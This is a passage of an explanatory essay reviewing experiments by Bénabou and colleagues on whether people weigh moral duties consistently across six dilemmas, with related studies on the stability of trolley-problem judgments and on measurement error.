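Most of the 15 correlations between pairs of dilemmas were close to zero, and some were negative. The highest was 0.19, between refusing the bribe and refusing the statement. This means that about 63% of the people who refused the bribe also refused the statement, compared with 39% of the others. The correlation between the trolley and the traffic lights was only 0.03, which means that about 40% of those who refused to redirect the money in the trolley dilemma waited at the lights, compared with 36% of the others.

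Suppose that people differed only in one general weight on duty and never made mistakes. The 20% who refused the bribe would have the highest weights, so they would also follow the rule in the other five dilemmas, where more people did. The 56% who made the repugnant statement would never follow a rule. If the six choices were instead independent, we could find the expected pattern by multiplying probabilities.

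| Rule-based choices out of six | Participants (approximate) | If one weight decided every choice | If the choices were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 56% | 9% |
| One | 27% | 5% | 28% |
| Two or three | 50% | 7% | 55% |
| Four or more | 10% | 32% | 9% |

Participants' choices in different situations look almost unrelated. Even if nobody had a general preference for results, we would expect about 9% of participants never to follow a rule. The actual figure was 10%, yet Bénabou and colleagues describe this group as behaving like standard economic agents.

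Confusion could also make choices look unrelated. To check for this, the researchers gave another 122 people versions of the dilemmas with the payoffs switched, so that telling the truth or supporting the environment also produced the better result. Between 88% and 96% chose the option that both principles favoured, so most people had understood the instructions. In the main experiment, the correlations stayed near zero when the researchers left out people who had failed comprehension questions or rushed.

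### Generous people are generous elsewhere

A week before or after the dilemmas, the same participants played games in which they could share money with a charity or another person, trust a partner with money, or contribute to a common pool. People behaved much more consistently across these games. The amount someone gave to charity in a dictator game correlated with the eight other measures at between 0.20 and 0.65.

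Bénabou and colleagues also looked for a single factor that could explain people's behaviour. For any six of the nine measures from these games, the strongest factor explained between 39% and 50% of the variation. For the six dilemmas, the strongest factor explained 23%, compared with the roughly 17% expected if the choices were completely unrelated.

People who refused to redirect the tuberculosis money weren't more generous either. They gave an average of 6.5 euros out of 20 to charity, and those who redirected it gave 0.13 euros more. People tend to trust someone who refuses to sacrifice a life, but those who refused were no more trusting or cooperative in these games. Waiting at the traffic lights was weakly linked to greater generosity, with correlations of up to 0.13. The link is in the same direction as in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiment.

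One of the games tested the difference between duty and results more directly. A first player chose between a lottery that would probably pay her and one that would probably pay the charity, and the participant then decided how much to give her. Some participants rewarded her for her choice, and others rewarded her for how the lottery turned out. Neither habit was a good predictor of participants' responses to the six dilemmas, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.13.

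### Real patients and imaginary ones

The tuberculosis trolley gave no clear evidence that people say one thing about sacrificing lives and do another. The rule-based choice was made by 24% of participants when it could really be carried out and 21% when it was hypothetical, a difference that could easily be chance. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points four times out of five, so a smaller effect remains possible. The real choices had only a 10% chance of being carried out, but a similar probability drastically changed people's behaviour in a test where they chose between money for themselves and a donation that would save a life.

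Bénabou and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments that also used apparently real stakes. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues had participants decide which mice would get an electric shock, although no shocks were ever delivered. These participants were significantly less likely to make the rule-based choice than others who only said what they would do. In 2015, Natalie Gold and colleagues let people divert meals from some children in an orphanage to others, and found no difference between what people did and what people judged to be right.

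These experiments differ in too many ways for us to say why real choices differed from hypothetical ones only in the experiment with mice. One possible reason is that a mouse about to get a shock is easy to picture, whereas nobody will ever know which tuberculosis patient would have lived, so a real choice about those patients may feel much like a hypothetical one.

Bostyn's experiment compared different groups of people, so its results show that real stakes can make people in general more willing to accept a sacrifice, but not whether the people who refuse in an imaginary case are the ones who refuse in a real one. In Bonn, participants answered both the tuberculosis question and the classic trolley question, a week apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.50. About two-thirds of the people who refused to redirect the money also refused to divert the trolley, compared with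 about one in seven of the others. So people's views about sacrificing lives carried over from one story to another, but they weren't closely related to how people dealt with lies, bribes or traffic lights.

### Are these dilemmas about duty?

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, asked David Hugh-Jones and Valerio Capraro to assess the study in 2025. Both rated it well, at 70 and 85 out of 100, but doubted it shows that people's preferences about duty are unstable in general.

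Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, objects that the tuberculosis dilemma may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative. One reason to agree is that Kant forbids treating a person merely as a means, but redirecting the money doesn't use the patient who dies in the first state as a means, since it would save the three people in the second state even if he recovered on his own. In this respect the dilemma resembles turning the trolley onto the siding rather than pushing the large man. Someone could follow Kant strictly and still redirect the money. The 22% who refused may have felt that the first five patients had a claim to money already set aside for them, or may have preferred not to interfere.

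David Reinstein, who managed the evaluation, doubts that the other dilemmas bring the intended duties to mind. Giving a participant 2 euros so that a charity gets more doesn't seem to him much like bribing a public official, and the lie reminds him of bluffing at poker. Hugh-Jones also questions whether economic experiments are the best way to find out people's ethical views.

These objections can't explain why so many people made the rule-based choice. Almost everyone chose the donation when they could get it by telling the truth, so something about the lie put off many of the 39% who refused to tell it. They may have felt a duty to be honest, or they may have felt sorry for the other participant, who would lose 2 euros by believing them.

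Capraro also objects that the result may depend on which dilemmas the researchers chose. A person may care a lot about one moral rule and little about another. Someone who never lies but happily runs red lights isn't inconsistent, and we could predict her behaviour well if we measured her attitude to each rule separately.

The correlations give this idea a little support. Refusing the bribe, refusing the statement and sticking with the cancelled donation were correlated with one another at 0.14 to 0.19. People who made these three choices also scored slightly higher on purity, one of the five moral concerns measured by the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Choices in the other three dilemmas had almost no relation to purity, or a slightly negative one. The choice about lying was most closely related to the choice about the trolley, with a correlation of 0.16. This may be because the first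 three choices keep a person out of something dirty, while a lie and a redirected trolley both leave someone worse off. But nobody predicted this pattern, and it may not appear in another sample.

### The same dilemma a week later

If people's weights changed from day to day, they would give different answers to the same question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each, someone could cause one death to save five people, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether he should. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories less recognisable.

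The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed by at least a point, but a move from 6 to 7 matters less than crossing the middle of the scale, from thinking that he should do it to thinking that he shouldn't, or the reverse. In the footbridge dilemma, 10% of participants crossed the middle, compared with 16% and 20% in two others. People who switched sides in those two moved by more than three points on average.

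An earlier study by Erik Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66, but it used people's average answers to five yes-or-no dilemmas. Averaging reduces the effect of stray answers, so single answers were probably less stable. General measures of morality are about as stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list results from 0.44, for an interview about moral reasoning, to 0.82, for the purity questions in one study of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

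Some people may have had good reasons to change their answers after thinking about the dilemma for a week. Even if none had good reasons, these results suggest that most people have a fairly settled view about sacrificing one person to save five. We don't know whether their views about bribes or repugnant statements are as settled, because the participants in Bonn answered those questions only once.

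### What one answer can tell us

A yes-or-no choice only roughly measures the weight a person gives to a rule. Suppose Ruth refuses to lie whenever the charity would gain less than 16 euros, and Tom refuses whenever it would gain less than 500. Both refuse when 15 euros are at stake, so they look the same. Someone who refuses only below 14 euros would lie for 15, and so looks like a different type from Ruth, though their thresholds are almost identical.

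Roughness also limits how strongly two choices can be correlated. Even if a single weight determined both choices, the correlation between refusing the bribe and refusing the statement could be at most about 0.56, because the shares who refused were so different. The observed correlation of 0.19 is about a third of that maximum, so it is less trivial than it looks.

Careless or wavering answers lower correlations further. If two choices each correlate at 0.5 with a repetition of themselves, as the two trolley stories did with each other, the observed correlation between them will be half the true one. The average correlation between the six dilemmas was about 0.04, so the true figure would be about 0.08. For the true figure to be 0.4, the dilemmas would have to correlate at only 0.1 with a repetition of themselves, which would make them almost useless as measurements of anything.

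Researchers can compensate for rough questions by asking more of them. If the average correlation between questions is r, the total score on k questions has a correlation of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

with the total score on k similar questions. For the six dilemmas, with r = 0.04, that is only 0.2. Reaching 0.7, which psychologists often regard as adequate, would take about 56 dilemmas. For the games about generosity, where a typical correlation is about 0.35, it would take five games. So a general weight on duty might exist, but it would have so little influence on any single choice that we could hardly use it to predict one.

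Judgments also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments that compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save only a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act on its own, but as better when they judged the two together, probably because comparing the acts made the difference in lives saved easier to see. How much weight a person gives the rule against direct killing therefore seems to depend partly on whether she sees the alternative.

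In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway argues that responses to dilemmas don't show whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians, but can still help researchers study the psychological processes behind their judgments. The six-dilemma study supports the first point. Someone's refusal to divert a trolley is very weak evidence of whether she follows rules in general.

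### Letting participants leave it to chance

Participants may also have been inconsistent because they found the dilemmas hard. If two options seem about equally good, a person may choose one for no particular reason. In November 2024, Bénabou and colleagues registered a plan to test this by letting people randomise. Instead of choosing option A or B, a participant names a whole number from 0 to 10, which sets the probability that the researchers carry out B. For example, naming 3 sets it at 30%.

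The plan is to split 480 participants into three groups. The first faces five of the original dilemmas, without the traffic lights. The second faces the switched versions, in which the rule and the results agree, and the third plays games about sharing and trust. The researchers predict that the first group will randomise most often.

If A scores a points for a participant and B scores b, then naming the number n gives her an expected score of

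a + (n/10)(b − a).

The expected score is highest at 10 if b is larger than a, and at 0 if a is larger, so someone who maximises it will choose a number in between only if the two are equal. People might also choose one because they want to give each principle its share, like those who compromised in the war dilemma, or simply because the researchers offered the option. The other two groups help to rule out that last explanation, because people who choose numbers in between just because they can should also do so when the choice is easy.

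The original experiment recorded only yes-or-no answers, so a person who was almost indifferent between lying and telling the truth looked the same as one who would never lie. A scale from 0 to 10 might separate them and reveal correlations across situations that the original data missed. The registered hypotheses only concern how many people randomise, but the same data could be used to look for these correlations.

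The experiment's registry entry gives no results. EconPapers' index page *Details about Roland Benabou*, updated in November 2026, lists no version of the paper later than 2024. Henkel told The Unjournal that the researchers were working on a new version and would use the evaluations to improve it.

### No weights, many weights or bad measurements

Bénabou and colleagues suspect that people have only vague ideas about what they ought to prefer in these dilemmas, so minor cues can sway them. They suggest that economists may need to change their models more fundamentally than by adding a term for duty. But the results could also mean that each person has a separate, stable weight for each rule, or one general weight that the dilemmas measure badly. These explanations predict different results if researchers repeat the questions.

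| Explanation | Same dilemma, a week apart | Two stories about the same rule | Averages of many dilemmas, one rule against another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stable weights | Little agreement | Little agreement | Little agreement |
| A separate weight for each rule | Strong agreement | Strong agreement | Little agreement |
| One general weight, badly measured | Some agreement | Some agreement | Strong agreement |

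So far, researchers have mostly applied the first two tests to sacrificial dilemmas, and the results favour a separate weight for these dilemmas. The correlations were 0.66 for the same dilemmas a week apart and 0.50 for two different stories. Both figures should be near zero if people had no stable weights, and answers to trolley dilemmas should have predicted people's other choices better if one general weight governed them all.

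The evidence for honesty is more indirect. Gibson and colleagues' questionnaire about honesty helped to predict which students would lie, and this suggests a stable attitude to lying. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who refuse to make a repugnant statement one week also refuse the next. Bénabou and colleagues may be right that small cues determine what people choose in that dilemma, and in those about the bribe and the group donation.

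A theory with a separate weight for each rule is less useful than one with a general weight, because observing how Ruth keeps promises wouldn't tell us how she treats queues, and the theory would be closer to a list of her habits. The small correlations in Bonn hint that "don't harm a particular person" and "stay out of anything dirty" might be two of the few broad motives that Isaac wanted theorists to rely on. Nobody has checked whether people who show a high degree of Kantian morality (a high k) in experimental games are also unusually honest or keep more promises.

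To settle this, an experiment would need to give people several dilemmas for each rule, with different amounts at stake, and test the same people again after a week. Using three amounts instead of one would distinguish Ruth from Tom, because she would lie for 100 euros and he wouldn't.
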